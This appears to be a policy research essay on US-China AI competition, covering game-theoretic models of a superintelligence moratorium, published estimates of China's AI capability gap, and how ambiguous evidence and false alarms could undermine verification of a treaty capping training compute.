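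Their inequality requires D to be greater than 1 − 1/V, not 1/V as they claim, for the agreement to be stable regardless of how quickly cheating comes to light. If winning is worth 4, the chance of catastrophe must be above 75%, not 25%.

Their test asks only whether a state would cheat on a rival that it expects to comply. A state that suspects its rival has more reason to cheat, and the trust threshold shows how much more. Assume that if both cheat at the same time, each has an even chance of winning. With V at 1.5 and D at 10%, the thresholds are:

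| Chance that the first cheat wins | Value of cheating alone (T) | Value if only the rival cheats (S) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.945 | 0.405 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 55% | 0.743 | 0.608 | 0.21 |

All three agreements pass their test. In the first, however, a state should cheat if it thinks there is more than a 17% chance that its rival is about to cheat. Faster detection gives a cheating state less time to build a lead, so each state can tolerate much more doubt about the other.

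Rules built into the chips are meant to block cheating directly, but Aarne and Petrie point out that if one state found a way around them, its rival's chips would still obey them. The cheating state's chance of winning could then be higher than under an agreement that only detects cheating. Under an agreement that relies on detection, however, both sides keep large amounts of unrestricted compute and could start a very fast race if the agreement collapsed.

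A leading state also has to want to join an agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join. But with the values in their example, racing is worth 1.08 to such a state, so it would stay out unless the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 17% or the laggard offered concessions. A state that overestimates its lead may therefore refuse an agreement it would have accepted if it had known how large its lead really was.

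They assume that losing to a rival is as bad as a nuclear war or a takeover by AI, and they accept that this is unrealistic. They also assume that every detected violation is real, which rules out false alarms.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models when a state would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists can show it is safe. In the model, two states know how far one leads the other, and each chooses to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence it has built, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

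They measure the harm from that catastrophe, C, against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. If the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and the outcome depends closely on capability, their formulas give two thresholds for C. Below 1.6, both states race. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. In between, each pauses if it expects the other to, so whether they race depends on trust.

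Greater uncertainty about who would win makes a pause easier. If the model's uncertainty parameter doubles, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe the parameter as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations raising it makes a lead less decisive, so the result agrees with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding.

An unequal race is harder to stop. If one state is 0.2 ahead, it will gladly join a joint pause, but the state behind will join only if C is at least 3.6. Suppose that C is 2 and the states are actually level, so that a joint pause could hold. If one state wrongly believes that it is 0.2 behind, it will race, because C is below 3.6. This mistake about capability is enough to break the pause, even though the state expects its rival to keep its word and would pause if it knew they were level.

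The model also assumes that one state still wins when both pause under a moratorium, but with no risk of catastrophe. Its payoffs therefore describe two states developing superintelligence slowly and in perfect safety, rather than halting. A real ban would have to give the leading state some other reason to accept it, since neither state would win.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see the harm from losing control as large. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes. This evidence shows that people are more worried, but not whether either government thinks the harm would equal the benefit of winning or be 10 times as large.

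### When transparency helps, and what the models leave out

Evidence about compliance has the clearest benefits. It reduces what a state can gain by cheating and what it loses if its rival cheats, so the agreement can hold even if the states are more suspicious of each other. The evidence works better if both sides can see it, because each then knows what the other is reacting to. A disclosure about intentions helps if a hostile state would lose too much by imitating it.

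In a race without an agreement, evidence about capability makes states safer if they are far apart or if luck plays a large part, but adds danger if they are hostile, close and competing for a decisive lead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, however, a joint pause is easiest when the two states are level. Proof that neither is ahead could therefore help them reach an agreement, but it could also make them race more recklessly if the agreement failed.

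None of these models includes both effects. An inspection might show that a rival is complying and also reveal how good its systems are, and these two findings would have opposing effects on the inspecting state's willingness to show restraint. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modelled a related problem, in which the inspections that verify an agreement also expose military secrets.

Most of the models also exclude the kind of mistake that produced the missile gap. Their states are uncertain, but their probability estimates are correct on average, whereas American agencies overestimated the Soviet missile force year after year. Acemoglu and Wolitzky allow a state's initial distrust to be mistaken, but only if both sides know how strong it is. None of the models includes rival agencies that gain from high estimates, officials who report the worst case as if it were the likely one, or inspectors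 who disagree about what they have seen. Each state is a single player that knows its own payoffs, although a real government may be divided about whether it prefers joint restraint.

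## Estimates of how far Chinese AI is behind, 2024 to 2026

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that misjudges its position in the race can break a pause it would otherwise have kept. American leaders have no agreed figure for their lead over China in AI, yet many treat that lead as the limit on how far they can slow down. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and says nobody had a clear answer.

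They would also have struggled to say how large the lead was. Estimates published in 2026 of how far China's best AI systems trail America's in capability ranged from a few weeks to a year.

### The published figures

American and Chinese developers sell access to their models or let people download them, so outsiders can give both countries' systems the same tests. The US government does this through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

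*How far behind are open models?*, a statistical study posted online, examines 17 tests separately to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which are available only through the developer's service. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the best American models are closed.

Other estimates express the gap as a percentage. Stanford University published one, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a series by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gives a later figure.

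| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best US models | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models with best US models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight with closed models | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
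| UK AISI | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Stanford, March 2026 | Ratings on a public leaderboard | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June 2026 | Performance of US and Chinese models | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| China Daily, October 2026 | Performance of top US and Chinese models | about 3% |

### From test scores to months

CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model's chance of solving the task is

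p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)).

A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ solves it half the time. Analysts find the values of θ and δ that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They then rescale θ so that an extra 200 points triples the odds of success.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 800. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. To express the gap in months, CAISI identified the American model that V4 most resembled, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

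A gap in months depends heavily on when American companies happened to release their models. Two Chinese models from April 2026 show this, using scores that Epoch AI published:

| Chinese model | Released | Index score | First US model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5 months |

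The scores differ by less than two points, but one model is eight months behind and the other is five months behind, because American scores barely rose between August and November 2025. Epoch's uncertainty ranges are about 148 to 157 for the first model and 148 to 159 for the second, so the three-month difference could easily be noise.

A given gap in points doesn't always correspond to the same number of months. Epoch found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, in 2026. It compared those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

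Percentages are even harder to interpret. On the kind of leaderboard that Stanford used, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the operators turn the votes into ratings like those in chess. If the top model is rated 1,500, a rival 2.7% lower is about 40 points behind, and voters would prefer the top model about 56% of the time. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the operators had set every rating 1,000 points lower, the same 40-point gap would be 8%, with no change in the votes.

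Even on tests with a true zero, the percentage gap depends on the difficulty of the questions. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 was 3% behind GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest, where both got nearly everything right, and 44% behind on a hard programming test.

### Public tests, private tests and unreleased models

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. In CAISI's results, V4 stayed close to the American models on several well-known public tests. It fell far behind on two tests whose questions DeepSeek couldn't easily have seen, and furthest behind GPT-5.5 on a cyber test built from challenges on an existing platform:

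| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | from an existing platform | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 46% | 71% |

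A developer can train a model on published test questions, deliberately or because copies are all over the internet, and the model then scores higher than its abilities warrant. DeepSeek could also choose which results to publish. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing the scores, so it couldn't drop ones that made V4 look good. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on the science test, which makes it unlikely that CAISI had set the model up badly.

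The private tests may also measure different skills. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a whole program in another language, which takes longer than answering most exam questions. Some of the gap could come from V4 being weak at long tasks, even if DeepSeek never trained on any test questions. V4 also did badly on the cyber challenges, which came from an existing platform, and this suggests that secret questions don't explain the whole gap.

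*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across many more models. For each test, it takes a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. DeepSeek's R1, for example, reached several scores in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached in September 2024, a lag of 4.3 months. The recent results are much the same when the only open models counted are Chinese.

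The study also lists reasons why private tests might exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI paid for one of the private mathematics tests and has seen most of its problems. But the study speculates that the American lead may be larger in everyday work than on any test, because American companies have more business customers to learn from.

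American models do not always do best on private questions. In November 2026 an Israeli firm called A Security built new websites with planted flaws, which no model could have seen in training, and asked seven models to find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws, more than any of the five American models. The firm ran every model inside its own hacking software, and the American entrants included a small, cheap Google model, so the test was not a straightforward comparison of each country's best models. But it shows how much the ranking depends on the task.

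Outside tests cover only released models. Epoch dates models by public release, but according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their most capable models for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead. The two-month figure is a personal estimate, but release dates probably do understate the lead.

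### DeepSeek R1 and the end of an underestimate

The call for a new Manhattan Project described earlier came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in November 2024. The commission wanted a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The criticism of its evidence concerned China's intentions, and a country can have very good AI without its government planning to use it to dominate others.

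Many people were making the opposite mistake about capability. In late 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled the best American models and which the company claimed had cost only $6 million to train. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day (80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss across US technology stocks at $1 trillion.

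The fall in share prices shows that R1 surprised investors, but they may have been reacting to its cost more than its quality. If developers could train good models so cheaply, they might need fewer of Nvidia's chips. The test results, which showed a lag of four months rather than three years, are better evidence that people had underestimated China.

Some of them then overcorrected. By the study's figures, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. CAISI's tests later in 2025 fit that account. In September, CAISI reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. In December, it called Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. Qian thinks that many Americans are nonetheless "still living in the DeepSeek shock".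 They concede that China trails on tests but suspect it has some advantage the tests don't capture.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3, caused a second shock when it came out on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, measured a 13-point improvement over K2.6 on its index, which made K3 third in the world. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded with a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind. On 22 July Chow wrote that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", but also quoted Fedasiuk as saying that nobody truly knew what was going on.

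The next day, the American and British testing bodies published a much worse result for K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked K3 to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

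In a second test, K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts.

These results don't contradict K3's third place, because a model can be good at general work and much weaker at hacking. They are preliminary and cover only cyber skills. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore describes the abilities of each country's models rather than what a member of the public could get them to do.

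K3, which had ranked near the top, had fallen to ninth by mid-September, behind newer American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The measured gap is narrowest just after a strong Chinese release and widens again with each American one, so people can support a claim that China has caught up, or that it is falling behind, by choosing a suitable date. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months.

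### Copying, and what a slowdown would do to the gap

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber security agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced American models. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends another company's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American companies had already made similar accusations. In February Anthropic reported some 16 million exchanges by Chinese companies, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September it attributed 151 million to Alibaba, according to ChinaTalk.

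The accusations came from companies that were losing business to cheaper Chinese models, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much anyone learned from them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps. It calculates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. On past trends, this should have produced a lead of about 13 months, and the institute thinks distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months. The remaining lead is close to the gap that Epoch measures, but the gap could also be that small because computing power matters less, and Chinese engineers are more inventive, than the institute assumes. ChinaTalk rejects that explanation, arguing that companies with more chips can run more experiments.

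If the estimate is roughly right, it weakens a common argument against restraint. Amodei assumes that Chinese projects would continue at full speed while American ones slowed down. But if half of Chinese developers' catching up depends on American models, they would slow down too. In ChinaTalk's example, American companies hold new models back for an extra six months. Their Chinese rivals would lose about six months of new material to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Copying also helps more with catching up than with overtaking, since a student model has less to gain once it matches its teacher.

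The estimate rests on little evidence, and its assumptions may not last. Anthropic says new protections, such as hiding a model's detailed reasoning, have cut the data available to copiers by 90 to 99%, but it expects people to find ways around them. If the protections work, the gap should grow even without a slowdown. But Chinese developers would then depend less on American models, so an American pause would slow them less.

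Similar estimates can also support opposite policies. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. ChinaTalk starts from a lead of six to seven months and concludes that the United States probably has enough of a lead to slow down. Better measurement won't settle this disagreement, because it is about how much lead is enough and how China would react.

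It is also hard to show that any single estimate caused a policy. Chow reports that the July releases left Washington asking how tightly to control access to American models and whether to restrict Chinese ones at home. The government warned about distillation seven weeks after K3, but the first company disclosures came months before K3, so the government might well have issued its warning without it.

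### What Beijing wants, and what Chinese writers think Washington wants

Estimates of the gap measure what Chinese models can do, not whether the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence, which matters more for a restraint agreement. Rendall and colleagues concluded in 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The American government has been much more open about its ambitions. Trump has written that whoever wins AI wins, and his government's AI plan is called "Winning the Race".

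China's conduct is hard to interpret because a shortage of chips and a lack of interest in racing would look much the same from outside. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. The industry might look like this whether the government wanted to race but couldn't get the hardware or mainly wanted useful products. Outsiders could tell which was true only if China got enough chips to choose.

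Official statements are weak evidence on either side. Qian complains that Americans read ambitious Chinese policy documents as if they described achievements. China has presented AI internationally as a way to help industry and poorer countries, and its officials have warned about AI's risks to security. A government that was secretly racing could make the same statements, so they are cheap talk in Fearon's sense.

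There is less evidence on how Chinese analysts see American aims. One example is a preface to a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The business site Huxiu republished it as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The CNAS report puts Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind and lists military, cyber and biological dangers. The preface, from the journal *Wenhua Zongheng*, argues that these warnings serve to lobby the American state to suppress China. It says the United States has long been able to use its control of software, payments and satellite navigation as a weapon, and that hawks are alarmed because cheap Chinese AI threatens that control. It advises readers not to take the report as objective fact.

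One preface can't show what the Chinese government believes. If officials do think this way, they will probably see an American proposal for a joint slowdown as a way to lock in the American lead. Some American writing would support that suspicion. Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace also says that a key part of the plan is to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". He thinks this lead makes a safe slowdown possible, but a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the plan is meant to keep China behind. Acheson similarly assumed that the Chinese knew the United States was no threat to them.

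### Who gains from a high or low estimate

In the United States, companies that oppose regulation benefit from estimates of a narrow gap, because they can say that any delay would let China take the lead. Officials who want credit for keeping the country ahead benefit when the gap looks wide. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI is part of his department, and its duties include advancing American leadership in AI. Estimates of a wide gap also help people who want AI development to slow down, and both ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours use theirs to argue that a slowdown would be safer than it seems.

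Supporters of export controls on chips can cite a wide gap as evidence that the controls are working, or a narrow gap as evidence that the country needs stricter ones.

Chinese companies want customers and investors to think their models are as good as American ones, and DeepSeek published the tests on which V4 looked best. State media have a similar interest, and China Daily called the 3% gap the lowest on record. Chow's article about the lead shrinking to weeks appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, which belongs to Alibaba, one of the companies whose new models he credited. The newspaper disclosed this. But a Chinese company that wants fewer export controls might prefer Washington to think it is harmless, and the *Wenhua Zongheng* preface both calls China a world leader in AI and dismisses American alarm.

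An interested party's estimate can still be right, as the Army's low missile figures were. CAISI chose its tests in advance, which protects against bias better than a claim of neutrality does. Other groups with different interests have arrived at similar figures.

### How far the missile-gap comparison holds

Many Americans underestimated the Soviet Union before Sputnik and China before R1, and both achievements made later exaggerations easier to believe. Real launches lent credibility to Khrushchev's claim of mass production, and DeepSeek's claims about V4 came after R1, which really was a good model.

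Analysts are again forecasting a rival's output from its resources, as they did in the 1950s with floor space in bomber factories. Some commentators now point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that industry uses almost two thirds of it and that power is useless for AI without advanced chips, which China lacks. People make a similar argument from a few famous scientists who returned to China. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

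The comparison with Soviet missiles is much weaker here, because claims about AI are easier to check. The CIA couldn't buy a Soviet missile and fire it, but CAISI ran V4 itself on cloud-based chips and published results within weeks. As a result, the disputed range for AI is only months, while forecasts of Soviet launchers were too high by a factor of dozens. Nearly all the AI estimates also agree that the United States is ahead. In 1959 many Americans wrongly thought the Soviet Union had overtaken them, whereas the worry about AI is mostly that China will overtake the United States later or is hiding something better.

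Nobody can check that second worry by testing released models. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A missile needs a launcher, which stays in one place and is easy to recognize. Once a developer has trained a model, it can copy it at almost no cost, and how much work the copies do depends on how many chips run them. A better algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' files. When a company uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research, there is no public record of how much the model helped.

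Chips and data centres are easier to count, and analysts have tried, as in the estimate of 16 to 1. But Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad and use smuggled chips, and even an exact count would not show how efficiently they used their computing power.

The missile gap ended when satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union to disprove the officers who thought it was hiding missiles in monasteries. There is no equivalent search for AI. If China has released no model that matches the best American ones, it probably doesn't have one, since its companies tend to publish quickly. But someone who suspects a secret state project can always reason as those officers did and answer that such a project wouldn't publish anything.

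An AI estimate also goes out of date much faster than a count of missile launchers. The launchers that analysts counted in 1961 would still be there a year later, but K3 dropped six places in two months. A negotiator who relied on the July ranking would have been wrong about K3's position by September.

The secrecy is also lopsided. China's leading companies publish their models' weights, so American officials can study them in detail. Chinese officials can test only the American models that companies choose to sell, and have to guess at the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic use internally for months. In the 1950s the Soviet Union was the closed society, and the United States made famous mistakes in estimating its strength. In AI, China may find it harder to estimate its rival's progress than the United States does, and much less is publicly known about how it makes those estimates.

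## Ambiguous evidence of cheating on a limit to AI training

Tests of released models show how good a rival's AI is, but not whether the rival is keeping a promise to stop at a certain level. A government that had signed a limit on AI training would have to judge its rival's compliance from sales records, satellite images, informants and similar evidence, but a complying rival can leave many of the same traces as a cheating one.

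### A draft limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty of this kind, to be led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

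The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 total arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no approval. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would ban another run of that size.

Inspectors can enforce this only if they know where the chips are. Each state would therefore register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and keep it at a site that inspectors can monitor. The draft also bans research that would let developers build general-purpose AI with much less compute.

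Two clauses make a false alarm more dangerous. The first writes a worst-case estimate into law by treating any unauthorised training over the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, which would also cover a company that had merely miscounted its operations. The second lets a member with credible evidence of such an attempt sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort. The draft requires any use of force to be necessary and proportionate, and has the treaty's governing council review it.

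### What a breach would look like, and what else looks the same

The most direct sign of cheating would be missing chips. If manufacturers' sales records show that a country bought far more chips than it has registered, the rest might be in a secret data centre. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China already. Those chips were smuggled to evade American export controls, not a treaty, and Beijing may not know where they all are. The draft treaty also counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, so if a company threw out old hardware without reporting it, those chips would be recorded as missing.

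The draft's timetable would create some of these gaps. It gives states 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip line, but an appendix estimates that registering clusters of about that size would take until the second year. An honest government could therefore be in breach for at least eight months, and a rival that found an unregistered cluster in that time would be correct to report a breach.

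Satellite images and electricity records can reveal an undeclared building that draws a great deal of power day and night, but cryptocurrency mines do that too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an official count of 137 such mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. Aluminium smelters need similar power lines, and Scher and colleagues suggest inspectors might have to visit all of them. Confirming that a building is a data centre doesn't prove a breach either. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, warns that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much.

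Inspectors inside a building can see at once whether it is a data centre, but they can't easily see what the chips are doing. The draft lets companies go on running existing models, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state could blur the difference between running a model and training one. Honest work can therefore look suspicious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations, which would be odd but could be true. Where inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off, which leaves much less to dispute.

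A state might also refuse to let inspectors in. Military and intelligence agencies have large computers that they don't want foreigners to see, and many of these have nothing to do with AI, so other states couldn't tell from a refusal whether the state was cheating. Russia's closed biological laboratories raised the same doubt in the 1990s.

Whistleblowers can report activity that satellites cannot see, and the draft treaty offers them protection and asylum. An honest whistleblower may still be wrong, because the treaty's technical body can approve runs above the limit for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, and an engineer who sees one of these runs may not know that it was approved. The offer of asylum also gives some people a reason to invent a story. A government can also plant a false informant, as the FBI and the US Army did when they told Moscow that the United States still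 had a biological weapons programme.

Intercepted messages can also be ambiguous. Two engineers who discuss a training run at ten times the limit may be planning one, but they may also be talking about an approved exception, preparing in case the treaty collapses, or boasting.

Finally, a rival might release a model that is much better than its permitted training should allow. The rival may have trained the model in secret, but it may also have copied an American model's answers, trained on the test questions, or found a better way of prompting an old model. A more efficient training method would also explain the improvement without breaking the compute limit, but deliberately looking for one would have broken the ban on research.

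### What one alarm means

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating. Each year its intelligence agencies review all the evidence and decide whether to raise an alarm. They raise one 80% of the time if the rival is cheating (the detection rate) and 10% of the time if it is complying (the false-alarm rate).

Of 1,000 rivals like this one, 50 would cheat, and the agencies would catch 40 of them. The other 950 would comply, but the agencies would raise false alarms about 95 of them. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be correct, so the probability that a rival is cheating after an alarm is about 30%.

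The rival is still about 70% likely to be complying. But with the payoffs in the first example of a trust threshold, a state needs to be at least 87.5% confident that its rival is complying to keep restraining itself. The alarm lowers the average payoff of restraint from 9 to 4.1, and that of racing only from 7.8 to 6.8. The state therefore leaves the agreement, even though its rival is probably keeping it and nobody in the government has reasoned badly.

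The result depends on what the government believed beforehand. A government that was 99% confident its rival was complying is still about 93% confident after the alarm, and it stays in the agreement. If it started at 80%, its confidence falls to 33%. Two officials who start with different levels of confidence can therefore reason correctly from the same report and give opposite advice.

The chance of a false alarm also grows over time. If each yearly review of a compliant rival has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Real reviews are not fully independent, because one flaw can affect them all, as the American formula for Soviet nuclear yields did. A shared flaw makes a decade without any false alarm more likely, but a flaw that causes one false alarm will probably cause more, and officials may mistake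 the repetition for confirmation.

With the prior probability and detection rate unchanged, other false-alarm rates give these results:

| False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm means cheating | Chance of at least one false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 97% |
| 10% | 30% | 65% |
| 5% | 46% | 40% |
| 1% | 81% | 10% |

Better detection protects an agreement by making false alarms rare, but it doesn't help the agreement survive one, because a more reliable alarm is more convincing. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, an alarm is such weak evidence that the state remains just confident enough to stay in the agreement. It would also stay after an alarm if the rival really was cheating.

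### How well could anyone detect a breach?

Published estimates measure narrower things than the rates in the example. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, in its sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts (enough power for about 10,000 H100s) and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

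A detection rate also doesn't show how often a program mistakes other buildings for data centres, which matters a lot when searching a whole country. If the program were wrong about 1% of 10,000 ordinary buildings, it would flag 100, but the draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections (inspections of suspected sites) per country each year.

Sales records cover more of the world's chips but give less information about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15%. The 15% figure is low partly because Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch finds sites through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier research, then estimates their power and compute from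 permits and company disclosures.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They use this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A pessimist could easily mistake the upper bound for an estimate of its actual size, as analysts did with the floor space of Soviet bomber factories.

For delays, Scher and colleagues give rough guesses of how long it would take to register clusters of each size. They also calculate how soon such a cluster could reach the 10^24 limit:

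| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to register such clusters | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | by day 1 | about 3 hours |
| 10,000 | by day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | by day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | by day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | by year 2 | 2 years |

The first two rows are possible only because states would have started looking before the treaty took effect. The guesses also rely heavily on owners reporting their chips and on each government searching its own territory, so they don't show how quickly a foreign agency would find a site that the host government was protecting.

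For comparison, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a detection rate of about 90%, the rate international nuclear inspectors aim for when someone diverts a significant amount of material. That rate is a target, not a measured result, and it is easier to notice material missing from a known plant than to find an unknown plant.

None of these figures measures the yearly chance that a government would catch a secret training project or accuse an innocent rival. Until someone can estimate those chances, the 30% in the example could be much too high or much too low.

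### A second source, and time to consult it

Suppose the government in the example has a second, independent source of evidence with the same error rates. If both sources raise an alarm, the probability of cheating is 77%. If only the first does, the probability falls to about 9%, and the government is confident enough to stay.

If the government acts only when both sources agree, the chance of a false alarm over ten years drops from 65% to 10%, but the chance of catching a cheating rival in any given year also drops, from 80% to 64%. These figures hold only if the sources are independent. Sales records and an informant might be, but two agencies that study the same satellite image are not.

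A state that suspects cheating can gather more evidence only if it has options between ignoring an alarm and leaving the agreement. The draft treaty provides several. A suspected state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which is half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation isn't good enough, the complaining state can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the decision to hold one. If the council finds a breach, it can respond with measures ranging from extra monitoring to the surrender of chips, sanctions and, in the end, force.

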